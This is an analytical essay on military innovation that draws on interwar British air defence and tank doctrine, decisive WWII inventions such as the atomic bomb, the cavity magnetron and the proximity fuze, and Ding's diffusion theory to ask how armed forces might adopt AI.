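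The evidence supports Posen better on money and numbers. The Cabinet created the home defence force in 1922–23 because it feared the French air force, even though its own planning rule was to assume no great war for ten years. In 1934 Edward Ellington, by then head of the RAF, saw no need for more than 17 fighter squadrons. Neville Chamberlain, the chancellor, persuaded the Cabinet to overrule him, and the new plan provided for 28. In late 1937 ministers gave fighters priority over heavy bombers, partly because they could not afford to match Germany's bomber force.

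Ministers decided how many fighters Britain would have, while officers worked out how to direct them. Even radar fits this division only loosely. Tizard had discussed electrical methods of early warning at the air defence headquarters in October 1934, months before his research committee first met. Robert Brooke-Popham, who commanded the headquarters, was hardly the outsider that Posen's theory requires. He had taught bombing doctrine as head of the RAF Staff College, but he asked for scientific help with warning and got it.

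Brooke-Popham's case is also hard to explain with Kier's approach, because a service whose leaders believed in the bomber still built the best air defence in the world. The approach would rule out very little if it explained this by giving the RAF a second, defensive culture, since it could then add cultures to any service as needed. Horowitz's costs don't explain why Britain built such a system and Germany didn't, since Germany could also have paid for one. Germany mostly didn't want one, because its air force expected to attack.

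All four theories mostly leave out people lower in the hierarchy. At Biggin Hill, the scientist B. G. Dickens worked on turning radar tracks into a course for the fighters, but the station commander, E. O. Grenfell, found a way to do this by eye. Adam Grissom's 2006 review of research on military innovation found that scholars had learned a lot about change that starts with ministers and generals but little about change that starts in field units.

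Kendrick Kuo argues in *Military Innovation and Technological Determinism* (2020) that Britain and the United States needed different kinds of aircraft carrier, whereas most accounts assume that there was one right way to use a carrier and ask why Britain missed it. Britain had bases near the waters where it expected to fight, and its ships there would face aircraft flying from land, while the Americans had to cross the Pacific. This explains the armoured decks of British carriers well. It does less to explain the slow Swordfish torpedo bomber, since a fleet within range of land-based fighters especially needed modern aircraft.

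### Kuo's challenge

In his work on tanks, Kuo argues that scholars have explained why armed forces innovate without checking whether innovation helps them (*The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, 2021, a draft that preceded his 2022 article in *International Security*). He cites Grissom's finding that "only reforms that produce greater military effectiveness are studied as innovations". Rosen wrote that he searched hard for a clear case of bad innovation in the American forces and found none, though the unescorted bomber raids on Schweinfurt look like a candidate. Isaacson and colleagues also built their list of indicators from three successful cases.

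This is a serious problem for the theories. Even if every success had a senior champion and good promotion prospects, these may not have caused the success, because failures may have had them too. British armour was one such failure. Its advocates had a theory of victory, the support of successive heads of the army and important commands.

Kuo's explanation of harmful innovation begins with the gap between the missions a government gives a military service and the resources it provides. If missions grow or resources shrink, but not both, Kuo calls the gap an undermatch. The service is under pressure but can still test new ideas slowly. If missions grow while resources shrink, he calls it a "wicked mismatch". Officers then fear that they will fail in war and that the government may decide it no longer needs their service.

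Kuo argues that desperate officers make three mistakes. They welcome radical proposals that promise to replace existing forces instead of adding to them. They give weak evidence too much credit. And they adopt the new method before answering its critics. In war, the new method cannot do the job alone, and the troops are out of practice in the old one.

### How Britain talked itself into all-tank brigades

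After 1918 the British army had to police an empire that had grown from a fifth to a quarter of the world's land. It also faced an insurgency in Ireland and, from 1925, had to help meet Britain's promise to guarantee Germany's borders with France and Belgium. Yet within two years of the armistice it had shrunk from 3.5 million men to 350,000. Henry Wilson, the head of the army, warned that it was "strong nowhere, weak everywhere". Its budget estimates fell by another quarter between 1922–23 and 1925–26. Rearmament gave little relief at first. According to Alexander, the Cabinet decision of 1934 that expanded the RAF also halved the sum proposed for the army.

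Fuller and the military writer Basil Liddell Hart claimed that fast armoured forces could win a European war, put down colonial revolts and even control riots, with fewer men and less money. Fuller thought that one mechanised division would be worth at least four ordinary ones, and that tanks would fight each other for supremacy while the infantry and artillery looked on.

The army tested the idea, and the tests went badly. In 1927 it formed the world's first fully mechanised brigade and set it to capture some high ground, but an infantry division marched overnight and got there first. In 1928 the same infantry division, with some armour of its own, fought the mechanised force and a cavalry brigade to a stalemate. In 1934 the army tried a more balanced force, with infantry and artillery alongside the tanks, but the opposing side blocked the force's retreat with mines and anti-tank guns.

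Tank supporters found a reason to discount each unfavourable trial. When umpires marked anti-tank guns with flags, Liddell Hart objected that flags were cheap and that real guns cost too much for any infantry division ever to have enough. Supporters also discounted the results because the tanks in the trials were old and few. After the 1934 defeat, tank officers blamed the commander, George Lindsay, who had wanted a division of all arms. The army then favoured Percy Hobart's independent tank brigade, which had almost no infantry or artillery. The last armoured division designed before the war had one infantry battalion, and the army raised the number to four because of wartime experience.

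Kuo disputes the well-established view, held by Murray and others, that Britain never built an army around its tank theorists' ideas. Kuo argues that the armoured divisions Britain did build followed those ideas closely. The two views are partly compatible, because Britain had very few armoured divisions before the war.

### The comparison with Germany

The German army was also short of men and money, but it had the narrower job of defending the country against France and Poland and preparing for a later war to overturn the Treaty of Versailles. No major political group in Germany accepted the treaty's limits, so officers expected the shortage to end. Secret rearmament began in 1927, and after 1933 Hitler gave the army far more money. Kuo treats the German case as an undermatch.

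The Germans considered radical ideas too, but dropped them. Seeckt, whose committees had carefully studied the lost war, hoped that a small professional force could strike before a large enemy army had mobilised. The French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 convinced the army that he had overestimated what such a force could do. Other officers proposed guerrilla war against an invader, but this failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929. The army then added tanks and radios to the methods it had used in 1918. It kept the anti-tank gun as its main defence against tanks and trained its tank crews to fall back and draw the enemy onto hidden guns.

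### The Desert War, 1941–42

Britain suffered a string of defeats in North Africa from March 1941, soon after Rommel arrived, until June 1942. Its only success in that period was the relief of Tobruk at the end of 1941, which came with heavy losses. Yet it usually had more infantry, tanks and artillery than its opponents, its tanks were about as good, and Hobart had trained its armour in the desert.

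British tank units repeatedly went looking for German tanks, which withdrew behind a screen of anti-tank guns. Infantry could have found those guns and artillery could have silenced them, but both were in the rear and had never learned to work with fast tanks. When the British tried to drive round the guns, they often met more.

Depending on tanks also weakened the infantry. Infantry commanders expected tanks to protect them from enemy tanks and refused to move without that protection, so in late 1941 the Eighth Army scattered its armour to reassure them. At the first battle of El Alamein, in July 1942, infantry brigades captured positions by night, but their supporting arms got lost or never set off. German tanks counterattacked at dawn and destroyed whole brigades.

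British results improved as commanders brought back older methods. At Alam Halfa, at the end of August, the British hid tanks and anti-tank guns in the folds of a ridge and held their fire until the German tanks were within 300 yards. More than 100 field guns then joined in. The Eighth Army spent most of the next two months rehearsing an attack much like those of 1918. The second battle of El Alamein opened with a bombardment that destroyed up to half of the enemy's anti-tank guns, and infantry advanced behind a moving barrage. Bernard Montgomery, the army's commander, had predicted 10 to 12 days of fighting and had the medical services prepare for 13,000 casualties. The battle lasted 12 days, and the army suffered 13,110 casualties.

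Kuo's best evidence is this change over time. Rommel commanded for most of the period, so his skill alone cannot explain why the British first lost and then won. But in 1942 Britain also received better tanks and anti-tank guns, and Rommel's supply line grew very long as he advanced into Egypt. Kuo accepts that no single cause decided these battles.

Scarcity is less clearly linked to radical ideas than those ideas are to defeat. Fuller planned his tank thrust against German headquarters in 1918, when the British army was enormous, so a shortage of money didn't create the idea, though it may explain why generals listened to it. Kuo also acknowledges that the German case does not directly test his theory, because he never claims that an undermatch guarantees good results. That leaves the desert campaigns as the only direct test. They are good evidence that giving up proven methods too early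 can ruin a promising weapon, but they cannot establish how often a "wicked mismatch" is the reason for such failures.

Drawing on Kuo's work, Tuck (2023) of King's College London values the ability to correct mistakes quickly above a detailed prediction of the next war. His reasons are that a radical change narrows a force's later choices and that both sides enter most wars with mistaken assumptions. The British army took 16 months of defeats to correct its mistake about tanks.

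### What to look for in AI adoption

Officers' careers are the first thing to examine under Rosen's theory. An armed force may hire thousands of AI specialists without changing how it fights if they all stay in a technical branch. A better sign of change would be officers who built their reputations by fighting with AI and then took command of ordinary combat units. Naming one AI officer in each service, as the Pentagon now requires, does not create a career path. Promotions are also limited as evidence because they can reflect a bad change, as Hobart's rise did in the British army.

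Kier's work suggests that integration depends partly on what officers regard as their proper job. A staff that sees planning as the mark of a good officer may let an AI model write its letters but never use it for planning. Counting the model's users would not reveal this. Interviews, course syllabuses and officers' stated reasons for rejecting a model's advice would be more useful.

Budgets are harder to interpret because the theories conflict. On Posen's view, it is a good sign when ministers who fear a particular enemy move money into AI over a service's objections. On Kuo's, it also matters where that money comes from. If a government is adding missions while cutting troops or proven weapons to pay for AI, it is repeating the conditions he found in interwar Britain. A budget that counts staff savings before any trial has shown that the staff are unnecessary would be a particularly bad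 sign. Isaacson and colleagues note the opposite possibility, that spare money helps a service to experiment.

Horowitz's distinction between financial cost and organisational change also applies to AI. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive. A force can avoid most of that cost by buying access to one, but it still has to reorganise itself. The share of AI spending that goes to data, personnel training and exercises may therefore be a better guide to how well a force will integrate AI than the total.

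In experiments, the AI-equipped side must be able to lose, and a loss must be able to change the plan. The British trials allowed for a loss, but a loss could not change the plan. Trials also need an opponent who jams links, plants false data or hides from sensors. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds partly because of supportive institutions that may be absent in war. Good performance in a company or a quiet headquarters is therefore not a realistic military test of a model.

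The loss of old skills is easy to overlook because nobody announces it. One way to check is to switch the planning system off during an exercise and see whether the staff can still plan the operation. Another is to see whether military schools still teach and grade the manual method. Dropping a skill can be right, as it was with the cavalry charge, but Britain erred by neglecting cooperation between infantry, artillery and tanks before it had good evidence that tanks could manage alone. It recovered in 1942 with the help of officers who had fought in 1918 and remembered the older methods. A force that let a model do its planning for twenty years would have few people left who remembered how to plan without it.

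## When has invention itself decided the outcome?

British and German tanks in the desert were about equally good, so tank quality cannot explain why one side kept winning. The same is true of the weapons in the interwar cases, which nearly every major power could build. A historian who studies only such contests will find that doctrine and organisation made the difference, even if a third army without the weapon would have lost to either side.

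Access was this equal because know-how crossed borders easily. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, point out that aircraft designers of the 1930s needed to master few disciplines, and that Germany went from having no significant aircraft industry to the forefront of aviation in three years. The research lead was close to zero, so the fielded lead depended almost entirely on the difference between the two sides' integration times. A fair test needs cases in which one side had something its enemy could not get, and the Second World War provides at least four.

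### The atomic bomb

On 6 August 1945, three weeks after the first nuclear test, one B-29 bomber destroyed most of Hiroshima with a single bomb. On the night of 9 March, General Curtis LeMay had changed tactics and sent his B-29s over Tokyo low at night with incendiaries, instead of high by day with explosives. The raid killed perhaps 100,000 people, at least as many as the Hiroshima bomb killed on the first day. But it took 279 aircraft, and a stronger defence might have shot down enough of them to limit the damage. Against the atomic bomb, a defender had to stop every aircraft, because any one of them could destroy most of a city, which no change of tactics could have achieved with ordinary bombs.

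Building the atomic bomb took more than 100,000 workers and about $2 billion, but that effort was part of the invention. Integrating the bomb into military operations was a small effort by comparison. The US Army Air Forces formed one special unit of about 1,800 people in December 1944, modified some B-29s, and had the crews practise dropping dummy bombs and turning sharply away from the blast. They had no combat experience with the bomb to draw on. *Technology and Military Doctrine* (Holley, 2004) uses nuclear weapons as its example of a case where doctrine has to go beyond what anyone has tried.

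The atomic bomb probably affected when the war with Japan ended more than who won it, since Japan had already lost most of its fleet and was under blockade. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August influenced Japan's leaders more than the bombs did.

The American nuclear monopoly also achieved less than American leaders might have hoped. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, the United States had about 50 bombs and about 30 aircraft that could carry them. Each bomb took a trained team about two days to assemble. A nuclear war against the Soviet Union would have needed much more integration than the two strikes on a nearly defeated Japan, which had needed little, and the United States had not done that work. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb built with the help of stolen designs. The CIA had thought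 mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

### Codebreaking

German forces enciphered much of their radio traffic on the Enigma machine, which an operator could set in about 159 quintillion ways. A clerk trying one setting a second would have needed about five trillion years to test them all, so hiring more clerks would not have solved the problem. Polish mathematicians worked out the military machine's wiring in 1932 and showed Britain and France their methods in July 1939.

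Alan Turing's bombe, a machine in use from 1940, avoided most of the search for Enigma settings. Codebreakers guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, and the bombe rejected every setting under which the guess led to a contradiction. Later versions took about 20 minutes to test all 17,576 positions for one choice of wheels.

Codebreaking was useful only with a large organisation behind it. By 1945 nearly 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and special units took its reports to commanders in the field. Before acting on a report, commanders needed a cover story, such as a reconnaissance flight that could have spotted the same target, so that Germany would not suspect its ciphers were broken and change them. Commanders also needed the means to act. In May 1941 Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the defence of Crete, had detailed knowledge of the German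 plan for an airborne invasion and still lost the island.

The Atlantic war in 1942 came close to an experiment, because Bletchley lost the technical means to read U-boat messages while its organisation stayed the same. On 1 February the Atlantic U-boats switched to an Enigma with a fourth wheel, and for ten months Bletchley could read almost none of their messages. Allied merchant shipping suffered its heaviest losses of the war that year. The missing decrypts explain only part of this, because Germany also had many more U-boats and had begun attacking poorly protected ships off the American coast. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley veteran and official historian, estimated that codebreaking shortened the war by at least two years, but this is an informed guess about how the war would have gone without it.

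### The cavity magnetron

Shorter radar wavelengths allow smaller aerials, as Germany's sets had shown. For a dish, the beam width in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the diameter. British aircraft hunting submarines in 1941 used a wavelength of about 1.5 metres, so a 9-degree beam would have needed a dish nearly 12 metres across, which no patrol aircraft could carry, however well trained its crew. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, the same beam needs a dish less than 80 centimetres across.

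Engineers understood this but had no valve that produced enough power at such short wavelengths. In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, at the University of Birmingham, switched on a magnetron with cavities cut into a copper block. Electrons sweeping past the cavities set up radio waves in them, much as blowing across a bottle makes a note. The device produced about 400 watts, and industry soon raised its output to several kilowatts.

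From autumn 1942, U-boats carried a receiver that detected the older 1.5-metre radar early enough for them to dive. It could not detect the 10-centimetre radar that British patrol aircraft began using in March 1943. In May Germany lost 41 U-boats, and Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew most of the others from the North Atlantic convoy routes. The magnetron, which made the new radar possible, was only part of the reason, since the Allies by then also had more escorts, small aircraft carriers, longer-range aircraft and decrypted German messages.

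Getting the magnetron from the laboratory to those patrols had taken three years. Britain gave it to the United States in September 1940, which led to the founding of a radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that grew to nearly 4,000 people. The RAF then chose to give the first airborne sets to bombers rather than submarine hunters. Within days of the sets' first use in early 1943, German engineers had a magnetron from a crashed bomber. Yet U-boats had no effective warning receiver until that autumn.

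Japanese and Soviet engineers built similar magnetrons before Randall and Boot did, but neither country turned them into radar on anything like the Allied scale. The magnetron made the new radar possible, but the Allies also needed their laboratories and factories to gain an advantage from it.

### The proximity fuze

The proximity fuze is the best-measured of these inventions. Before 1943, anti-aircraft crews set a timer in each heavy shell, and a small error in the timer or the estimated range made the shell burst too early or too late. The proximity fuze contained a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. As the shell neared an aircraft, the reflected signal combined with the outgoing one to produce a ripple, which set off the charge. According to the U.S. Navy's *Antiaircraft Action Summary* (1945), the Navy proposed the fuze in August 1940 and had it in production by September 1942. On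 5 January 1943, the cruiser *Helena* became the first ship to shoot down an aircraft with it.

The figures below are for the Navy's 5-inch guns.

| Period | Ordinary shells per aircraft shot down | Proximity-fuzed shells per aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 508 | 155 |
| 1944 | 1,157 | 421 |
| 1945 | 627 | 366 |
| Whole war | 654 | 340 |

Over the whole war, then, a proximity-fuzed shell was about twice as effective, though the Navy's analysts estimated about three times. The raw figures are hard to interpret because ships did not choose their shells at random. The fast carrier groups used a high proportion of proximity fuzes and opened fire at 12,000 yards or more, where any shell is more likely to miss.

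Even so, proximity-fuzed shells accounted for only 15 per cent of the aircraft that ships' guns were seen to shoot down. The 40 mm gun, whose shells had to hit the target, accounted for 33 per cent. The fuze greatly improved one weapon in a defence that also depended on many others.

Crews could use the fuze within weeks of receiving it because it fitted their existing guns and they no longer had to set a timer. The hard part was production, because each fuze had to survive being fired from a gun and, according to HistoryNet, the design had to be suitable for manufacture in the millions. According to Defense Media Network, the developers inspected the factories, shut several down over poor components and travelled to the fronts to train users. German engineers knew the principle, but Germany could not produce the fuze.

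Secrecy protected this lead but delayed some of its benefits. The Allies preferred to fire the new shells over the sea, where the enemy could not recover a dud. They withheld the fuze from army artillery until they thought it was too late in the war for an enemy to respond (Naval Gazing, 2020).

Invention and reorganisation both helped Britain defend itself against the V-1 flying bomb. In July 1944 Britain moved its anti-aircraft guns to the south coast, where they could fire out to sea without endangering British fighters or the towns below. The guns now had proximity fuzes, magnetron radar and an electrical calculator that worked out where to aim. They destroyed about 17 per cent of the bombs that entered their zone in the first week and 74 per cent in the last week of August, but nobody can say how much each change contributed to the improvement.

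### What the exceptions have in common

These cases are a selected sample too, because all four inventions worked. Germany's V-2 rocket is a counterexample. It gave Germany an enormous technical lead that lasted until the end of the war but had almost no effect on the outcome. Germany fired some 3,000 of the rockets from September 1944, and the Allies could neither copy the V-2 in time nor shoot it down in flight. But each rocket carried only about a ton of explosive and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

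Integration therefore decides contests between sides with roughly equal access to a technology. Holley, who spent much of his career urging the US Air Force to take doctrine seriously, warned that better weapons are "no guarantee of victory" without it. But he also listed weapons "not inferior" to the enemy's among the things an armed force must have. When access is very unequal, doctrine can only partly compensate. Good tactics, for example, did little to help German U-boat crews against aircraft they could not detect.

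Integration still matters when access is unequal. Crete shows that exclusive knowledge can be worth little to a commander who cannot use it, and the Berlin blockade shows much the same about an exclusive weapon.

### Can a rival copy the invention?

Access depends partly on how hard an invention is to copy. Gilli and Gilli argue that complexity has made advanced weapons much harder to imitate than they were around 1900. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 has 5.6 million. Many scholars have assumed that copying is easier than inventing, because a latecomer can avoid the pioneer's costs and mistakes. Gilli and Gilli argue that this was true around 1900, before weapons became so complex.

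The more components a weapon has, the more ways they can interfere with one another. On a stealth aircraft, three screw heads that sit less than an eighth of an inch too high can make the plane detectable by radar. Engineers call making all the parts work together "systems integration", but it is part of invention because it happens before any armed force has the weapon.

An imitator therefore needs laboratories, test sites and experienced staff even to use a stolen design. Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning people learn it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records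 and most of the experts had left.

Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany matched it in three to five years, even though its navy had ignored early reports of the design and held back research on turbines. The two fleets were almost equally accurate at Jutland in 1916, where 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit.

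China had far more help in copying the American F-22 stealth fighter. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, and it obtained the wreck of an older American stealth aircraft. Yet after about twenty years of work, its J-20 was still inferior to the F-22, with weaker engines and less stealth.

The political scientist Robert Farley replied, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), that stealth is an unusually hard case. *Dreadnought* mostly recombined existing technology, and Japan and the United States had the idea first but built their ships more slowly. Farley thinks precision-guided weapons are a better modern comparison, and China has mastered those more effectively than stealth. In his view, whether a country acquires cruise missiles, ballistic missiles or even nuclear weapons depends mainly on whether it decides to pay for them. Countries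 can also gain know-how through the arms trade that they cannot get by spying.

A rival may not need to copy a weapon if it can counter it with something cheaper. Mauro Gilli called this a valid objection in an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*. He answered that China was also building carriers, fighters and submarines, so it evidently did not think missiles were enough. He also said that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", a judgment that the war in Ukraine soon overturned.

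China's later progress weakens the case but doesn't refute it. In *The Emergence of an Air and Space Superpower*, McCabe (2026) counts more than 320 J-20s built by early 2025, with another 120 a year to follow, and reports that China's PL-15 air-to-air missile somewhat outranges the latest American AMRAAM. McCabe also finds signs that the J-20 still has significant limits, including imperfect stealth. China needed a long time to copy the aircraft, as Gilli and Gilli expected, but it could become a serious opponent before its copy matched the original.

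AI only partly fits Gilli and Gilli's argument. Training a frontier model takes tacit skill that a rival cannot simply download, but the trained model is a file. Someone who steals it needs only suitable computers to run it, whereas someone who steals a fighter's blueprints still has to build the fighter. Gilli and Gilli expected fitting AI into weapons to be the hard part, requiring heavy investment and much trial and error.

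### Conditions to check against AI

The host of ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* told Michael Horowitz that some technology executives expect advanced AI to be a "Manhattan Project-type moment". Horowitz replied that its effect on national power was very uncertain. The wartime cases suggest that the comparison would hold under three conditions.

The inventor must keep the capability to itself for longer than it takes to integrate it. It can then use the capability before its rival has it, however good the rival is at integration. The atomic bomb easily met this condition, with a lead of four years and only weeks between the first test and the first use. For AI, the dates to compare are when one side first has a model that can do a particular military task, when its forces can use the model well, and when its rival gets an equivalent by any route, including theft. Secrecy matters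 most if the rival could cancel the advantage once it learned of it, as Germany could have done by changing its ciphers. An AI system that finds flaws in enemy software would have the same weakness, because the enemy could repair the flaws.

The invention must also greatly improve something that affects the result of a fight. The V-2 was a great advance in speed and range but not in useful destruction. A higher score on a general AI test is similarly weak evidence of a military advantage. Better measures, taken against an opponent who is trying to defeat the system, would be how many real targets a unit finds, how many decoys it attacks, or how many aircraft it loses.

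Finally, the capability must work without many other changes. An exercise could test this by giving a unit a much stronger model while keeping its staff, data, training and procedures the same. If the unit immediately does much better, the model resembles the proximity fuze, which improved guns that ships already had. If most of the gain appears only after the unit has new data links, retrained staff and a different way of planning, the model resembles the aircraft carrier. In that case, a rival who gets the model later could still be the first to use it well.

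## Will AI spread slowly, as electricity did?

Electricity resembled the aircraft carrier more than the proximity fuze, because most of its benefit came only after users reorganised their work. In a late nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners who replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts saved very little energy. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft.

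Electrifying factories took decades. Ding and Dafoe date the first industrial dynamo to the 1870s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and by 1919 they supplied 55 per cent. The full effect on productivity came in the 1920s. German factories electrified at a similar rate, from 20 per cent of their power in 1907 to 76 per cent in 1933, but stayed less productive than American ones because they integrated the new systems less efficiently.

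Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has many kinds of use across many industries, and needs complementary changes to deliver its full benefit. The steam engine and the computer also qualify. The screw doesn't, because nearly every industry uses it only to fasten things. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom followed in the 1990s. If AI is a general-purpose technology, an office that gives everyone a chatbot and changes nothing else will gain little, as factories did when they only replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor.

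### Ding's theory of great powers

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applies this idea to the rise and decline of great powers in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, and that this takes decades and depends on ordinary engineers more than on brilliant inventors. He rejects the "leading sectors" theory that a country rises by inventing first and dominating a few new industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024) summarises his three main cases.

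Inventors transformed British cotton spinning early in the period from about 1780 to 1840, but industrial output and total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) rose sharply only decades later. Ding therefore attributes that rise to the slow spread of machinery and the factory system across many industries. Mechanics' institutes helped this spread by teaching engineering in evening lectures.

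Between 1870 and 1914, Germany had the top chemists, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American firms adopted in one industry after another. Electricity could have contributed only a little by then, because its main effect on factories came after 1914.

Japan is the most useful case because the expected change of leader never happened. In the 1980s Japanese firms led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, so the leading-sectors theory implied that Japan would overtake the United States. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because American businesses used computers more widely, helped by a larger supply of software engineers and computer scientists.

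### China's diffusion deficit

Ding says a country has a "diffusion deficit" when it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. He develops the idea in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), after presenting the main figures to the Senate Intelligence Committee a year earlier. To measure the deficit, he sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups, innovation and diffusion. For example, the quality of a country's top three universities counts towards innovation, while links between businesses and universities count towards diffusion. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group, so a lower number is better.

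| Average world ranking, 2020 | Innovation | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

The United States and China were almost level on innovation but about 20 places apart on diffusion. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding's written testimony (2023), gives other evidence of the diffusion gap. In 2018 over 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate. In 2020–21 the United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China. Ding told the senators that analysts who looked only at innovation had made a similar mistake about the Soviet Union, overestimating its technological strength.

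These figures have weaknesses. Ding decided which indicators belonged in which group, and averaging rankings hides the size of the underlying differences. Conference papers are also an odd measure of how well a university trains ordinary engineers. Above all, the data are old. The same testimony put Chinese language models years behind international competitors. That gap has since shrunk to months, and Chinese businesses may have changed as quickly. *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025) reports that in April 2025 Ding still thought many Chinese companies used too little cloud computing. He also said it was too early to tell how well China would adopt AI at scale, in its economy or in the People's Liberation Army.

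Ding told the senators that his argument concerned economic growth and had "less bearing" on other ways in which AI could affect national security, a limit that people who cite him often omit. For military power, prestige and control of supply chains, he said, it might be right to put innovation first. His evidence from three industrial revolutions therefore cannot settle whether invention or integration matters more in war. It is still indirectly relevant, because productive economies tend to have more effective armed forces. Michael Beckley, whom Ding and Dafoe cite, found this pattern across hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987.

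### Electricity in war

Ding and Dafoe look to the history of electricity for direct evidence of military effects. They expect a general-purpose technology to strengthen armed forces through many separate uses and through higher industrial output, and they expect the largest effects to come late.

Electricity had many military uses. Searchlights helped defend harbours at night, gunners fired all of a ship's guns from one trigger, and the telegraph helped commanders to mobilise huge armies. Hardly anyone foresaw which uses would matter most. Magazines predicted deadly electric rays. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", but within ten years it was essential to the British fleet.

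Electricity also raised war production. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war, partly because its factories had cheap electric power. The proximity fuze and the submarine did not raise production in this way, because they did little for the rest of the economy.

The military effects took about as long as the civilian ones. The US Navy could have had radio in 1899 but needed about 15 years to make full use of it. Its captains were used to making their own decisions at sea and did not want orders from the shore. The German air force did not finish equipping its aircraft with radio until 1938. Radar relies on a property of radio waves that Heinrich Hertz discovered in 1888, half a century before the Battle of Britain.

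Ding and Dafoe's most original claim is that such a technology favours armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them. A navy can build a submarine with a small group of specialists, but electrifying all its operations takes thousands of electricians, a steady supply of parts and engineers who have already solved similar problems elsewhere. Fiske complained that most of the US Navy's best electricians left for civilian jobs. Chain Home also fits the claim, because it was built from parts that British industry could already supply.

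### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Ding and Dafoe test the claim by comparing Britain with Russia, whose army and navy were enthusiastic about electricity. The two services trained scientists, paid for research and bought more electrical equipment than anyone else in the country. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 Russian operators became the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat. But Russian industry was weak and depended on foreign firms for transformers and measuring instruments. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

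This contributed to Russia's defeat at Tannenberg in August 1914, where Germany captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers. One of the two Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their radio messages, so German commanders knew the Russian armies' marching orders. In the same war, British operators broke German codes and tracked German ships by their radio signals.

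Russia was also poorer overall than Britain, and its officers may have been slower to accept new ideas. Ding and Dafoe use submarines to separate these explanations from theirs. Submarines appeared in the same period and were at least as disruptive, but they had few other uses. If poverty or conservative officers were the problem, Russia should have fallen just as far behind in submarines. But it had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, its best classes matched foreign ones, and its crews fought well in the Black Sea.

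The comparison is clever but imperfect. Submarines were partly electrical, and Russia relied on German engines that it could no longer buy once the war began, so weak industry hurt its submarines too. A force can also excel at one weapon because a few good officers look after it, regardless of the country's industry. And the Russian defeat at Tannenberg had other causes besides poor communications. The example makes the role of civilian industry plausible, but it is a single case, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge.

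Their claim matters most for countries that expect to catch up cheaply. In 2018 Horowitz thought that AI might spread quickly to many armed forces if it stayed mainly commercial, which would narrow the gaps between them. Ding and Dafoe reply that, just as buying one dynamo does not electrify an army, a force that can buy or download an excellent model will still fall behind if its country has few people who can adapt models to particular jobs. A large number of competent AI engineers would then help the armed forces more than a few star researchers.

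They also estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counted from the advances in machine learning of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. This estimate is the weakest part of their argument because it relies on a single earlier technology. They themselves mention evidence that each new general-purpose technology has raised productivity sooner than the one before.

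### Objections to the theory

Ding answered several critics of his book in a 2025 roundtable. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) mostly accept that scholars have paid too much attention to invention, but they question how widely his theory applies.

Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight. Nobody can be sure in advance which technology will be general-purpose, so a government doesn't know what to spread. Ding replies that researchers can estimate this early, for instance by counting the fields of technology whose patents mention an invention. The objection is much weaker for AI, which keeps improving and already has uses in most industries. It is still uncertain how much else has to change for industries to make good use of it.

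Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a related problem. Ding says that good training systems spread technology, but he doesn't specify what makes a system good, so a system could be called good just because the technology spread. Ding concedes that the form of training has changed from evening lectures to university degrees, but says its purpose is still to give many people the relevant engineering skills. This only partly answers the objection. The theory would be easier to test if it said beforehand how many engineers a country needs and what training they should have.

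David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because it had far fewer people. By Ding's count it had about half as many, so it would have needed about twice the American output per person to match the size of the American economy. Ding answers that he measures power by combining an economy's size with its efficiency, and that Japan's total output reached 71 per cent of America's in the early 1990s. Japan was therefore a real challenger, but Kang's point still weakens the Japanese case. Although the slow spread of computers may help to explain why Japan's growth faded, its smaller population alone could explain why it did not take first place.

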